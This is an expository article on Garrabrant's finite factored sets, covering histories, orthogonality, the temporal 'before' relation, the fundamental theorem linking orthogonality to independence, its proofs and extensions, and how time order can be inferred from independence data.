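A **factorization** of a set S is a set B of non-trivial partitions of S, called **factors**, such that for each way of choosing one part from every factor, exactly one element of S lies in all the chosen parts. A partition is trivial if it has only one part. Leaving out trivial partitions is like ignoring 1 when factoring a whole number. A **finite factored set** is a finite set together with a factorization of it.

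Garrabrant presents factorization as the counterpart of partition. A partition breaks a set S into a sum of non-empty subsets, and a factorization breaks it into a product of non-trivial partitions.

Take the set of two-bit strings, S = {00, 01, 10, 11}. Three partitions divide it into pairs:

- X, the first bit: {00, 01} and {10, 11}
- Y, the second bit: {00, 10} and {01, 11}
- V, whether the bits differ: {00, 11} and {01, 10}

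The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to the size of S, so there is either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. This leaves four factorizations:

- {D}, where D is the partition into single elements, {00}, {01}, {10} and {11}
- {X, Y}
- {X, V}
- {Y, V}

X, Y and V together are not a factorization, because some combinations of their parts are impossible. For example, a string's two digits cannot both be 0 and also differ.

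A set with six elements has 61 factorizations. One has a single factor, and the other 60 each have two, given by the rows and columns when the elements are arranged in a two-by-three grid. There are 720 ways to arrange the elements, but reordering the rows or columns doesn't change the partitions, so each pair of factors appears 2 × 6 = 12 times. A set with eight elements has 1,681 factorizations, and a set with a prime number of elements has only one. Garrabrant was surprised that the sequence of these counts was missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which mathematicians use to check whether anyone has studied a sequence before, and added it in April 2021.

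### Histories

Suppose the factors are X and V. Each string then has a place in a grid:

| | Bits the same | Bits different |
|---|---|---|
| First bit 0 | 00 | 01 |
| First bit 1 | 11 | 10 |

The second bit, Y, is 0 on one diagonal and 1 on the other.

The **chimera function** combines two elements into one. For a set C of factors, χ_C(s, t) is the element that agrees with s on every factor in C and with t on every other factor. For example, if the factors are X (the first bit) and whether the two bits differ, then χ_{X}(00, 10) is 01, because its first bit matches that of 00 and its bits differ, as they do in 10. If the factors were X and Y (the second bit), the result would be 00, with the first bit from 00 and the second from 10. The function has older counterparts under other names.

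A set C of factors **generates** a partition P if χ_C(s, t) is in the same part of P as s for all s and t. In other words, changing the values of factors outside C never changes the value of P, so the factors in C are enough to compute it. The set {X} does not generate Y, because 00 and χ_{X}(00, 10) = 01 have different second bits. The set {V} does not generate Y either, but {X, V} does.

The **history** of P, written h(P), is the smallest set of factors that generates P. In the example:

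h(X) = {X}, h(V) = {V}, h(Y) = {X, V}

"Smallest" here means that the history is contained in every other set that generates P. It isn't obvious that such a set exists. If X, Y and V could all be factors, one could compute Y from {Y} or from {X, V}, and these sets have nothing in common. Factorizations rule out this kind of redundancy. If C and D both generate P, so does their intersection, because

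χ_{C∩D}(s, t) = χ_C(χ_D(s, t), t).

The inner step preserves P's value at s because D generates P, and the outer step preserves it because C generates P. The history is therefore the intersection of all the generating sets.

This argument works only if the set is finite. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant gave the example of an infinite string of 0s and 1s with one factor for each digit. Knowing every digit after any given position, such as the tenth or the millionth, is enough to tell whether the string has finitely many 1s. But no digit is in all of these sets, so there is no smallest set of digits that is enough.

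A history includes every factor that could matter, even one that often doesn't. Someone checking whether both bits are 1 can stop if the first is 0, but the history of this question is still {X, V}. Of the 15 partitions of S, the trivial one has an empty history, X and V each have a history of one factor, and the other 12 have the history {X, V}.

### Orthogonality and "before"

Two partitions are **orthogonal** if their histories have no factor in common. P is **before** Q if h(Q) contains h(P), and strictly before Q if h(Q) also contains at least one other factor. In the example, X and V are orthogonal, and both are strictly before Y.

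MIRI's transcript compares histories to past light cones in physics. An event's past light cone contains everything that could have influenced it. If one event can influence another, the first event's cone lies inside the second's.

The order depends on the factorization, as the four factorizations of the two-bit set show:

| Factors | h(X) | h(Y) | h(V) | Relation of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
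| X and V | {X} | {X, V} | {V} | X strictly before Y |
| X and Y | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} | orthogonal |
| Y and V | {Y, V} | {Y} | {V} | Y strictly before X |
| D | {D} | {D} | {D} | each before the other |

The set of possibilities alone therefore doesn't put its variables in any order.

A coarser partition is never later than a finer one, because whatever is enough to compute the finer one also computes the coarser one. The history of the common refinement of two partitions is the union of their histories. So if P is orthogonal to Q and to R, it is also orthogonal to Q and R taken together. Probabilistic independence doesn't always behave this way. If the two bits are fair coin flips, X is independent of Y and of V, but Y and V together determine X. No factorization makes all three orthogonal to each other.

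The history of a factor contains only that factor, so only the trivial partition is strictly before it. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant called factors "primitive" and compared them to prime numbers, whose only smaller divisor is 1.

"Before" can also be defined without mentioning histories. P is before Q exactly when every partition orthogonal to Q is also orthogonal to P. If h(P) is contained in h(Q), then any partition whose history shares no factor with h(Q) also shares none with h(P). Conversely, if h(P) contains a factor b that is not in h(Q), then b, itself a partition, is orthogonal to Q but not to P.

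In the two-bit example, only the trivial partition is orthogonal to Y. It is also orthogonal to X, so X is before Y. Y is not before X, because V is orthogonal to X but not to Y.

This equivalence is useful because orthogonality shows up in data as independence, while "before" does not show up directly. Garrabrant also thinks defining time through orthogonality makes sense outside factored sets. In principle, the definition could apply to any collection of variables with a suitable notion of which ones are separate from each other.

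### Conditioning on an event

Since conditioning can create or remove dependence, histories have to change with it. The **conditional history** of P given an event E, written h(P | E), is the smallest set H of factors that meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** any two elements of E that agree on all the factors in H are in the same part of P.
- **Mixing:** for any s and t in E, χ_H(s, t) is also in E.

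Sufficiency is the old requirement restricted to E. To see why mixing is necessary, suppose the factors are X and V and we learn that the second bit is 0. Only two strings remain:

| | Bits the same | Bits different |
|---|---|---|
| First bit 0 | 00 | |
| First bit 1 | | 10 |

The set of factors {X} is sufficient to find the first bit, and so is {V}, because the first bit is now 0 exactly when the bits are the same. The empty set is not sufficient, since the first bit could still be 0 or 1. Without the mixing condition there would be two minimal sets and no smallest one, so conditional history would not be well defined.

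The mixing condition excludes {X} and {V} because χ_{X}(00, 10) is 01 and χ_{V}(00, 10) is 11, and neither string has 0 as its second bit. So h(X | Y = 0) and h(V | Y = 0) are both {X, V}.

Mixing fails here because the remaining strings do not form a rectangle in the grid. The event "the first bit is 0" leaves a complete row. Given that event, {V} satisfies the mixing condition and is the history of V, while the history of X is empty because the event fixes its value. According to Garrabrant, the condition ensures that conditioning on E does not entangle any factor in H with a factor outside H.

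P and Q are **orthogonal given E** if h(P | E) and h(Q | E) have no factor in common. They are orthogonal given a partition if they are orthogonal given each of its parts. X and V are therefore orthogonal, but not given Y. This is the pattern of a collider, as with the rain and the broken pipe.

Conditional histories also handle the example that is a problem for d-separation, which consists of a list of two coin flips, their average, and a noisy reading of the average. The factors are the two coins and the instrument's error. The list and the average each have both coins as their history, and the reading's history contains all three factors.

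If the average is ½, the coins landed differently. The list's conditional history is then still both coins, but the reading's is only the error. If the average is 0 or 1, we also know the list, so its conditional history is empty. The list and the reading are therefore orthogonal given the average. If we know the list, we also know the average, so the average's conditional history is empty, and the average and the reading are orthogonal given the list.

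Conditional orthogonality can represent both facts because, unlike d-separation, it doesn't satisfy the intersection axiom. In the talk that introduced factored sets, Garrabrant argued that the axiom is undesirable because it doesn't work well with determinism.

Conditional orthogonality also captures the independence of tip and mood that D-separation misses in the restaurant example. The price and the total determine the tip, so given both, the tip has an empty history and is orthogonal to the mood. Unlike D-separation, conditional orthogonality depends on which function of price and tip the total is, because each variable in a factored set is a specific partition.

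### Sources of randomness and clock time

In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant said that for inference from data, the factors are best thought of as independent sources of randomness. If Q depends partly on an earlier variable P, the factors are whatever determines P and the additional randomness that goes into Q, rather than P and Q themselves. Factors therefore play the role of the background variables in Pearl's structural causal models. In the graph rain → pavement → slip, rain has one factor in its history, the state of the pavement has two, and slipping has three.

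A variable X is "before" a variable Y if Y depends on every source of randomness that X depends on. Whether this ordering should be called time depends partly on how well it matches the order of events on a clock.

It matches well in the talk's example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the cells of the starting board. A cell's state after one step depends on a square of 9 starting cells, and after two steps on a square of 25. One cell's state is strictly before another's exactly when it comes earlier and is close enough to influence the other in the steps between them. Two cells are orthogonal if their squares do not overlap.

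This example compares only single cells, though. A fact about the whole starting board can be strictly after a fact about the next step. If the board has 25 cells, whether the number of live cells at the start is odd depends on all 25 factors, while the centre cell's state after one step depends on only 9 of them.

"Before" can also differ from clock order in simpler cases. If someone flips a coin at noon and another at one o'clock, the results are orthogonal, and neither is before the other. If someone writes down the noon result a week later without error, the note has the same history as the noon result. The note is therefore strictly before the pair of results, even though it was written days after both flips.

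There is no measure of duration either, because the order comes only from comparing sets. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, commented in the talk's chat, which MIRI published, that every other way of thinking about time he knew, such as general relativity, was "super geometric".

### Causation

In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), a post from the week of the talk, Garrabrant's short description of time is that it "is causality". He was not trying to describe clocks. In the talk he used "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably, though he allowed that there might be more to say about the difference. "Before" still differs from causation in Pearl's sense.

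Unlike causal graphs, factored sets do not distinguish a variable from a perfect copy of it. Suppose air pressure determines the reading of a perfect barometer and also influences whether there is a storm. The causal graph is barometer ← pressure → storm, and moving the needle by hand would not change the weather. In a factored set, the reading and the pressure are the same partition, so both are strictly before the storm. If the needle sometimes sticks, the reading has an extra factor in its history and is no longer before the storm.

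Garrabrant accepts this consequence. He told AXRP that he sees nothing real in a variable beyond the information it contains, and that this may be his deepest disagreement with Pearl. If two variables are copies, he thinks it makes no sense to ask which one a third variable responds to. This position is reasonable if the only goal is to predict storms, but not for deciding whether to adjust the barometer.

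Factored sets also differ from structural causal models in how they handle interventions. In a factored set, one can always change the value of one factor and keep the rest. But suppose the factors are X and V, and we start with 00 and want to change the second bit to 1. We could change V and get 01, or change X and get 11. In a structural causal model, an intervention on the second bit overrides that bit's equation and leaves its causes alone. A factored set has no such equation, so it doesn't determine which change to make.

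The order can even reverse the arrows of a natural causal graph. For example, one might draw an arrow from a list of two coin flips to the first flip, since the first flip is a function of the list, but in the factored set the first flip is strictly before the list. Garrabrant intended coarse descriptions to come no later than detailed ones, to remove the loops that appear when an agent's prediction of the future influences its actions.

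In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor puts a large sum in a box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. The prediction comes before your choice in physical time. But if the predictor can't be wrong, the prediction and the choice are the same partition, so neither is strictly before the other. Garrabrant says the problem seems to contain a loop only because logical time and physical time run in different directions.

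The harder case is a person who can also examine the prediction before choosing. Garrabrant argues that such a prediction must leave out some detail, because the person's reasoning could not contain a full simulation of itself. The prediction is then a coarser version of what the person does, so it could be strictly before what the person does.

### Grue and bleen

"Before" can also order concepts, with no events involved. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so why should we expect emeralds examined later to be green rather than grue, which would make them blue? Calling "grue" an artificial combination of colour and date doesn't settle the question, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", could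 say the same about "green".

Garrabrant's version replaces the date with a number. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with the number and the colour chosen independently. It is bleen if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. This is the two-bit example with colour as X, number as V, and grue or bleen as Y. Colour has one factor in its history and grueness has both, so colour is strictly before grueness. Garrabrant takes this to mean that colour is the more primitive concept and grueness is derived from it.

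The definitions alone do not determine whether colour or grueness is primitive, because one could also choose grueness and number as the factors and define blue as "a bleen 0 or a grue 1". The assumption that colour and number vary independently favours colour. If 70% of symbols are blue whatever their number, then 70% of the 0s are bleen but only 30% of the 1s are. Grueness and number are therefore not independent, so they can't both be factors.

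In the talk, Garrabrant hoped that factored sets could do for the claim that blue and grue are indistinguishable what Pearl did for the saying that correlation does not imply causation. Factored sets provide a criterion for preferring colour, but applying it requires data on symbols of both kinds. In Goodman's puzzle, every emerald so far was examined before the date, which is like having seen only 0s. Green and grue coincide among those emeralds, so we cannot use patterns of independence to tell them apart until the date has passed.

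## The theorem linking orthogonality to independence

The definitions of orthogonality and "before" contain no probabilities, so something has to connect them with data. In 2021, Garrabrant supplied the connection with the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets:

**Two variables are orthogonal given a third if and only if they are independent given the third in every distribution that makes the factors independent.**

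In such a distribution, the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of the parts it belongs to, one from each factor. For example, the two-bit strings can be factored into X (the first bit) and V (whether the bits differ). If the first bit is 0 with probability p and the bits are the same with probability q, then 00 has probability pq, 01 has p(1 − q), 11 has (1 − p)q and 10 has (1 − p)(1 − q).

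X and V are orthogonal and are independent for all p and q. X and the second bit, Y, are not orthogonal, because X belongs to both histories. By the theorem, some distribution must make them dependent. For example, if p = q = 0.9, then X is 0 with probability 0.9 and Y is 0 with probability 0.82. If they were independent, both would be 0 with probability 0.738, but the actual probability is 0.81.

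X and Y can still be independent in particular distributions. If q = 1/2, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit is. This independence does not make X and Y orthogonal, because it disappears when q changes.

Orthogonality unsurprisingly implies independence, since orthogonal variables depend on separate sources of randomness. The converse, which is harder to prove, means that histories are enough to identify every independence the factors guarantee, so no other definition based on the factors alone could reveal more.

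### The proof with polynomials

Garrabrant's proof turns events into polynomials. Each part of each factor becomes an unknown. Here x₀ and x₁ stand for the two values of the first bit, v₀ for "the bits are the same" and v₁ for "the bits differ". An element becomes the product of the unknowns for its parts, and an event becomes the sum of its elements' products. If Q(E) is the polynomial of event E and S is the set of all four strings, then:

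- Q(X = 0) = x₀v₀ + x₀v₁ = x₀(v₀ + v₁)
- Q(V = 0) = x₀v₀ + x₁v₀ = v₀(x₀ + x₁)
- Q(Y = 0) = x₀v₀ + x₁v₁
- Q(S) = (x₀ + x₁)(v₀ + v₁)

Replacing the unknowns with probabilities turns Q(E) into the probability of E, but how a polynomial factors is informative even without the probabilities. The polynomial for X = 0 is the product of a polynomial in X's unknowns and one in V's. The polynomial for Y = 0 can't be factored this way, because learning that the second bit is 0 makes X and V dependent.

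In general, each piece that can't be split further involves one group of factors. The groups are the smallest ones that satisfy the mixing condition from the definition of conditional history. For Y = 0, the only such group is X and V together.

Let a, b and c be values of variables A, B and C. The equation for independence given c has an exact counterpart in polynomials:

Q(a and c) · Q(b and c) = Q(a and b and c) · Q(c)

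The central lemma is that A and B are orthogonal given C exactly when this equation holds for all values. Orthogonality also follows if Q(c) divides the left side.

When nothing is known, c is the whole set S. For X = 0 and V = 0, the left side is x₀v₀(x₀ + x₁)(v₀ + v₁), which equals x₀v₀ · Q(S), as the lemma requires. For X = 0 and Y = 0, the left side is x₀(v₀ + v₁)(x₀v₀ + x₁v₁). Q(S) does not divide this polynomial because x₀ + x₁ does not divide it.

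The lemma also shows why X and V stop being orthogonal once we know Y. Given Y = 0, the only string with X = 0 is 00, which is also the only string with V = 0. The left side is therefore x₀²v₀², which x₀v₀ + x₁v₁ does not divide.

To prove the lemma, first suppose A and B are orthogonal given C. Let H be the history of A given c. Each of the four polynomials is the product of a piece for the factors in H and a piece for the other factors. Only the piece for H depends on a, and only the other piece depends on b. Both sides of the equation are then products of the same four pieces.

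Conversely, suppose Q(c) always divides the left side, but the two histories given c share a factor. This factor appears in some unsplittable piece of Q(c). Like a prime number, an unsplittable polynomial that divides a product must divide one of its terms. The piece must therefore divide Q(a and c) for every a, or Q(b and c) for every b, because if it failed for some a and some b, it could not divide their product. In the first case, the factors in the piece make no difference to the value of A, so the shared factor is not in A's history. In the second case, the shared factor is not in B's history for the same reason. Either case contradicts the assumption that the factor is in both histories.

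The last step is to get from probabilities to polynomials. Suppose A and B are independent given C in every distribution on the factored set. Any positive numbers can be rescaled into probabilities, so the two sides of the equation are equal for all positive values of the unknowns. Two polynomials that agree on all positive numbers are identical, so the lemma applies.

### Changing one factor at a time

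In their 2024 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues give a different proof, developed by co-author Matthias Mayer. It is based on how the probability of an event changes when we change the distribution of a single factor. If no such change ever affects the probability, the factor is irrelevant to the event.

Suppose events A and B are independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Take two of these distributions that differ in only one factor. Let A have probability a in one and a′ in the other, and let B have probabilities b and b′. The average of the two distributions also makes the factors independent, because only one factor differs. A and B must be independent in the average too, so

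(a + a′)/2 · (b + b′)/2 = (ab + a′b′)/2.

This simplifies to (a − a′)(b − b′) = 0, so the change can affect at most one of the events. The argument also works for probabilities conditional on a third event.

Mayer then shows that if a factor is relevant to A in even one case, it is irrelevant to B in all cases. The longest part of the proof shows that an event's history contains exactly the factors that are relevant to it. The histories of A and B therefore can't overlap.

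In the two-bit example, Y is 0 with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Changing p changes this probability unless q = 1/2, so X is relevant to Y and belongs in its history.

Garrabrant and colleagues also strengthen the theorem. They show that two variables are orthogonal if they are independent in some distribution and in all sufficiently similar ones, without assuming independence in every distribution. If we move gradually from one distribution to another by mixing their factors in changing proportions, the difference between the two sides of the independence equation is again a polynomial in the proportion. If this polynomial is zero over an interval, it is zero everywhere, so the variables are also independent in the second distribution.

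Each distribution in the two-bit example is a point (p, q) in a square. X and Y are independent on the line q = 1/2 and on the two edges where X is constant. These lines contain no disc, so every point on them is arbitrarily close to points where X and Y are dependent.

This result gives a reason to infer orthogonality from an independence in data, since the independence would otherwise be an exact coincidence. The faithfulness assumption for causal graphs has the same justification. Both are weaker when data is limited, because q = 0.51 then looks like q = 1/2.

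### Which rules orthogonality obeys

Researchers often compare notions of independence by the general rules they obey. This table follows the comparison by Garrabrant and colleagues. A ⊥ B means that A is independent of B, d-separated from B or orthogonal to B, depending on the column.

| Rule | Independence | d-separation | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Symmetry:** if A ⊥ B given D, then B ⊥ A given D | yes | yes | yes |
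| **Decomposition:** if A ⊥ (B, C) given D, then A ⊥ B given D | yes | yes | yes |
| **Weak union:** if A ⊥ (B, C) given D, then A ⊥ C given (B, D) | yes | yes | yes |
| **Contraction:** if A ⊥ B given D and A ⊥ C given (B, D), then A ⊥ (B, C) given D | yes | yes | yes |
| **Intersection:** if A ⊥ B given (C, D) and A ⊥ C given (B, D), then A ⊥ (B, C) given D | no | yes | no |
| **Composition:** if A ⊥ B given D and A ⊥ C given D, then A ⊥ (B, C) given D | no | yes | yes |

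The fundamental theorem explains why orthogonality obeys the rules in the first four rows. Independence obeys these rules in each distribution, so the relation "independent in every distribution" obeys them too.

Orthogonality violates intersection, so it can handle the list, its average and the noisy reading. It treats functions of variables like any other variables, so a variable can even be orthogonal to itself given another. This happens exactly when the other variable determines it, because its conditional history must then be empty. Orthogonality can therefore express that one variable is a function of another.

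Composition holds for orthogonality because the history of two variables together is the union of their histories. Independence does not always satisfy composition. Suppose we encrypt the message 1011 with the random key 0110 using XOR, which writes 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree, to get 1101. If every bit of the key is a fair coin flip, the message is independent of the key and also of the encrypted text. But the key and the encrypted text together determine the message.

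In a factored set with the message and the key as factors, the history of the encrypted text contains both, so the message is not orthogonal to the encrypted text, and composition holds. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that independence is about whether one variable provides information about another, while orthogonality is about whether they share a source of randomness. The cipher's security is a matter of independence. Orthogonality can't establish it because it depends on the key's exact probabilities, which the factors don't specify.

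This limitation matters for logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Garrabrant hoped to infer from those probabilities which statements come before others. But if four possibilities are equally likely, as with two fair coin flips, the independences among the three ways to divide them into pairs violate composition, so orthogonality can't match them all. Garrabrant expects distributions close to this one to come up often in logical induction and considers them a major obstacle.

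### From causal graphs to factored spaces

Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space model. Each variable in the graph gets one factor for every combination of values its parents can have. Each factor determines the variable's value when the parents have that combination.

Suppose the graph is X → Y, where X is whether a patient is critically ill and Y is whether the patient dies. X has no parents, so it gets one factor. Y gets two, one for each value of X. Each factor has two values, so there are eight elements:

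| Critically ill? | Dies if not critically ill? | Dies if critically ill? | X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | not ill, survives |
| no | no | yes | not ill, survives |
| no | yes | no | not ill, dies |
| no | yes | yes | not ill, dies |
| yes | no | no | ill, survives |
| yes | no | yes | ill, dies |
| yes | yes | no | ill, survives |
| yes | yes | yes | ill, dies |

The last column shows the function from elements to observations. Two elements map to each observation because one of the two factors for Y is always unused. Each element therefore also specifies what would have happened in the other case, as response functions do in earlier causal models.

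If 60% of patients are critically ill, and 1/4 of the other patients and 2/3 of the critically ill die, the probabilities of "yes" for the three factors are 0.6, 1/4 and 2/3. The probability that a patient is critically ill and dies is 0.6 · 2/3 = 0.4. In general, every distribution that satisfies the graph's Markov condition comes from exactly one choice of probabilities for the factors.

X has one factor in its history and Y has all three, so X is strictly before Y. In any graph, a variable's history consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors. Therefore, one variable is strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor of the other.

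The construction also turns d-separation into orthogonality. The graph rain → pavement → slip has one factor for rain, two for the pavement and two for slipping. Given that the pavement is wet, whether John slips depends only on the factor for slipping on wet pavement. The conditional history of rain contains the rain factor and both pavement factors, because wet pavement limits which combinations of their values are possible. The two histories do not overlap, and the same holds if the pavement is dry, so rain and slipping are orthogonal given the pavement, just as the pavement d-separates them in the graph.

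Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for all sets of variables in every graph. The classical theorem, that d-separation finds every independence a graph implies, then becomes the special case of the fundamental theorem in which the variables are nodes. However, their proof of the agreement relies on the classical theorem, so it doesn't give a new proof of that theorem. They say a direct proof is possible but don't give one.

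The translation preserves the whole graph, because orthogonality and "before" are together enough to reconstruct it. Mayer (2025) points out in *A Theory of Structural Independence* that d-separation determines which variables are linked, and ancestry determines the direction of each link. But the factored space can be far larger than the graph, since a variable with six two-valued parents needs 64 factors of its own.

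### What factored spaces can represent that graphs can't

The larger space is useful because it covers more variables. The graph X → Y has two nodes, but the eight elements above have 4,140 partitions, and the theorem applies to all of them. To analyze a function of X and Y in a causal graph, one would have to add it as a node, and d-separation could then miss independences.

Garrabrant and colleagues extend the idea of a perfect map from graphs to factored space models, so that the two can be compared precisely. A factored space model is a perfect map for a chosen set of variables if those variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent. If a graph is a perfect map of a distribution, so is the factored space model constructed from it. The converse is false, and in this sense the 2024 paper calls factored space models more expressive than graphs.

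For example, no graph with the list, the average and the noisy reading as its nodes is a perfect map, but a factored space model with the coins and the instrument's error as its factors is one, barring numerical coincidences.

The paper's formal proof uses a simpler but less convincing example, in which one variable can be 0, 1 or 2 and a second indicates whether the first is above 0. The second variable is independent of itself given the first. No graph can represent this, because one node never d-separates another from itself. But people normally use d-separation only to compare different nodes, and a single arrow from the first variable to the second is enough for that.

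Some of the added expressiveness comes from unobserved factors, not from functions of variables. The definition allows a factored space model to have unobserved factors, while the graph's nodes must be the observed variables. Suppose two shops each advertise, and the weather affects sales at both. Sales at the two shops are dependent, but each shop's advertising is independent of the other's sales. If the weather is unobserved, no graph of the two advertising budgets and the two sales figures is a perfect map, because the edge between the sales figures would have to point both ways. A factored space model can be a perfect map here, but so could a causal graph with an extra node for the weather.

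Some distributions have no factored space model that is a perfect map. The distribution of the message, the key and the encrypted text is one example if the key's bits are fair, because its independences violate composition.

### Infinitely many possibilities

The 2021 theorem requires a finite set, which rules out continuous quantities such as temperature. Garrabrant wanted a more general theory partly to describe continuous time, since one variable can come before another without time advancing in discrete steps. He conjectured that the theorem would still hold for finitely many factors with infinitely many values, but expected it to fail for infinitely many factors.

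His example is equivalent to an infinite sequence of independent digits, each 0 or 1. The questions of whether every digit is 0 and whether every digit is 1 are independent in every distribution, even though both depend on all the digits and it therefore seems they should not be orthogonal. "All 0" can have positive probability only if the chance of a 1 approaches zero along the sequence, and "all 1" only if that chance approaches one. At least one of the events therefore has probability zero, which makes the two questions independent.

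Mayer extends the theorem to any number of factors and to continuous variables. The main difficulty is conditioning on a variable such as temperature, where each exact value has probability zero, so we cannot define a history separately for each value. Mayer defines the history for all values at once, as a set of factors that can vary with the temperature, and ignores differences that have probability zero. In place of the mixing condition, the factors in the set must stay independent of the others once the temperature is known. A smallest such set always exists.

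Factoring polynomials no longer works in this setting, so Mayer generalizes the proof that changes one factor at a time. The result has the same form as before. Two variables are independent given a third in all the relevant distributions exactly when their histories do not overlap. Mayer also shows that independence without orthogonality is still exceptional, since arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can destroy the independence.

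The "relevant distributions" depend on a reference distribution chosen at the start. The theorem covers only distributions that give probability zero to every event that has probability zero in the reference. If there are finitely many factors and each factor's values can be put in a list, even an infinite one, one can choose a reference that gives every combination of values a positive probability. The restriction then excludes no distributions, so the theorem proves Garrabrant's conjecture in this case.

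With continuous factors, Mayer's theorem is a modified version of the conjecture. Suppose a factor is a number between 0 and 1 with a uniform reference distribution. The number is exactly 1/2 with probability zero, so the question of whether it is 1/2 has an empty history. Under Garrabrant's original definition, its history contains the factor. Some distributions give 1/2 a positive probability, but no single reference distribution can cover every distribution that gives a particular number positive probability. Mayer suggests removing the reference distribution as future work.

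For infinitely many factors, the reference distribution removes Garrabrant's counterexample. At least one of "all 0" and "all 1" must have probability zero in the reference, so the corresponding question has an empty history and the two questions are orthogonal. The theorem still holds, but we have to give up the intuition that questions about all the same digits can't be orthogonal. The same approach works for the question of whether a sequence contains finitely many 1s, which has no smallest sufficient set of digits. By a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov, the answer is "yes" with probability 0 or 1 whenever the digits are independent, so Mayer's theory treats the question as already settled and gives it an empty history.

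Garrabrant had considered three ways to define orthogonality for infinitely many factors. He favoured merging the factors into finitely many groups, and conjectured that the alternatives would break at least one of the rules that orthogonality obeys in the finite case. Mayer's definition is close to one of those alternatives, in which a history is the intersection of all sufficient sets of factors. It differs by ignoring events of probability zero, and it obeys all of the rules.

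## Inferring time order from independence data

If two variables are independent and this is not a numerical coincidence, the fundamental theorem implies that their histories do not overlap. Inferring an order in time requires working backwards from facts about independence to the histories that could have produced them. Garrabrant defined this problem in the 2021 paper and solved two small cases.

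### Models that fit the evidence

Let Ω be the set of outcomes that an observer can tell apart. Garrabrant looks for a **factored set model** of Ω, which consists of a finite factored set S and a function f from S to Ω. The function gives the outcome the observer would see for each element of S. Several elements of S may give the same outcome, so the model can include hidden structure that a factorization of Ω itself could not. Some outcomes in Ω may correspond to no element of S.

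A variable on Ω is also a variable on S, because each element of S maps to an outcome in Ω and the variable assigns that outcome a value. The variable therefore has a history in the model, even though the observer never sees the factors.

The evidence is an **orthogonality database**, which consists of two lists of triples (X, Y, Z). X must be orthogonal to Y given Z for every triple in the first list, and must not be for any triple in the second. A model fits if it satisfies both lists. The database implies that X is before Y if the history of X is strictly contained in the history of Y in every model that fits.

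If one model fits the database, infinitely many do, since one can always add a coin flip that doesn't affect the value of f. An order that holds in all of them is therefore a strong conclusion. Adding entries to the database can only rule out models, so it can't overturn that order. One can therefore prove an order from two or three entries and ignore the rest.

### A sent bit and a received bit

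In the two-bit example, X is the first bit, Y is the second and V is whether they differ. Suppose someone sends X over a noisy line and Y is the bit that arrives, so V is whether there was an error.

Two entries are enough to show that X is before Y. X is orthogonal to V, and V is not orthogonal to itself, which means that V is not constant. In any model that fits:

1. The received bit and the presence or absence of an error together determine the sent bit. So h(X) is contained in h(Y) ∪ h(V).
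2. h(X) has no factor in common with h(V), so h(X) is contained in h(Y).
3. The same argument with X and V swapped shows that h(V) is contained in h(Y).
4. V is not constant, so h(V) contains at least one factor. This factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so X is strictly before Y.

Now suppose the sender transmits a 1 with probability 0.3, and errors occur with probability 0.2 whatever the sender transmits. The four outcomes have these probabilities:

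| | Received 0 | Received 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Sent 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

An observer who has only this table can recover the order. The sent bit X and the received bit Y are dependent, since a 1 arrives 20% of the time after a 0 and 80% of the time after a 1. The error rate is 20% for both sent bits, so X is independent of the error V. But V is not independent of Y, because 10% of the received 0s are wrong, compared with 37% of the received 1s. If we read the independence of X and V as orthogonality, then X is before Y.

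A graph method given only X and Y can't distinguish X → Y from Y → X, because both graphs fit any table. If we add V as a third node, the standard method also finds the answer. X and V are independent, and both are linked to Y, so the graph must be the collider X → Y ← V. For two bits, finding the right factored set is no easier than guessing V directly. The advantage of factored sets here is that they lead us to consider V at all.

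The conclusion that X is before Y also doesn't imply that X causes Y. Suppose a computer sends the same bit to Alice over a perfect line and to Bob over the noisy one. Alice's bit and Bob's bit then have the probabilities in the table, so Alice's bit is before Bob's, but neither influences the other, as with the barometer and the storm.

Mayer proves a result closer to causation by also assuming that every variable in the causal model has some randomness of its own. Y can then depend on X's own randomness only through X, so if X is before Y, X must be an ancestor of Y in the causal graph. Alice's bit violates the assumption because it is an exact copy of the computer's.

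### Three bits

Adding variables to a graph stops working in Garrabrant's second example, which has three bits. Suppose a relay station receives Y and passes on a bit Z, sometimes incorrectly. The database has six entries:

- X is orthogonal to V.
- X is orthogonal to Z given Y, and so is V.
- X is not orthogonal to Z, and neither is V.
- Z is not orthogonal to itself given Y, so Y does not determine Z.

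Garrabrant first shows that some model fits. Its factors are X, V and a third factor with three values: "copy Y", "output 0" and "output 1". The model has 2 · 2 · 3 = 12 elements for only eight observable outcomes, so the definition has to allow hidden structure. For example, "copy Y" and "output 0" give the same outcome when Y is 0.

He then proves that X is before Y and Y is before Z in every model that fits. The first claim follows from the argument for the first two bits, which also shows that h(Y) = h(X) ∪ h(V).

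The second half of the proof uses conditional histories. Once we know Y, the factors behind X and V become dependent on each other, so a variable's history given Y must contain either all the factors in h(Y) or none. The history of X given Y contains all of them, and Z is orthogonal to X given Y, so the history of Z given Y contains none. The factors in h(Y) can therefore affect Z only through Y.

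At least one of these factors affects Z, because X and Z are not orthogonal. Changing Y can therefore change Z for some values of the factors outside h(Y). Every factor in h(Y) can change Y, so each can also change Z, and h(Y) is contained in h(Z). h(Z) must contain at least one more factor, because Y does not determine Z.

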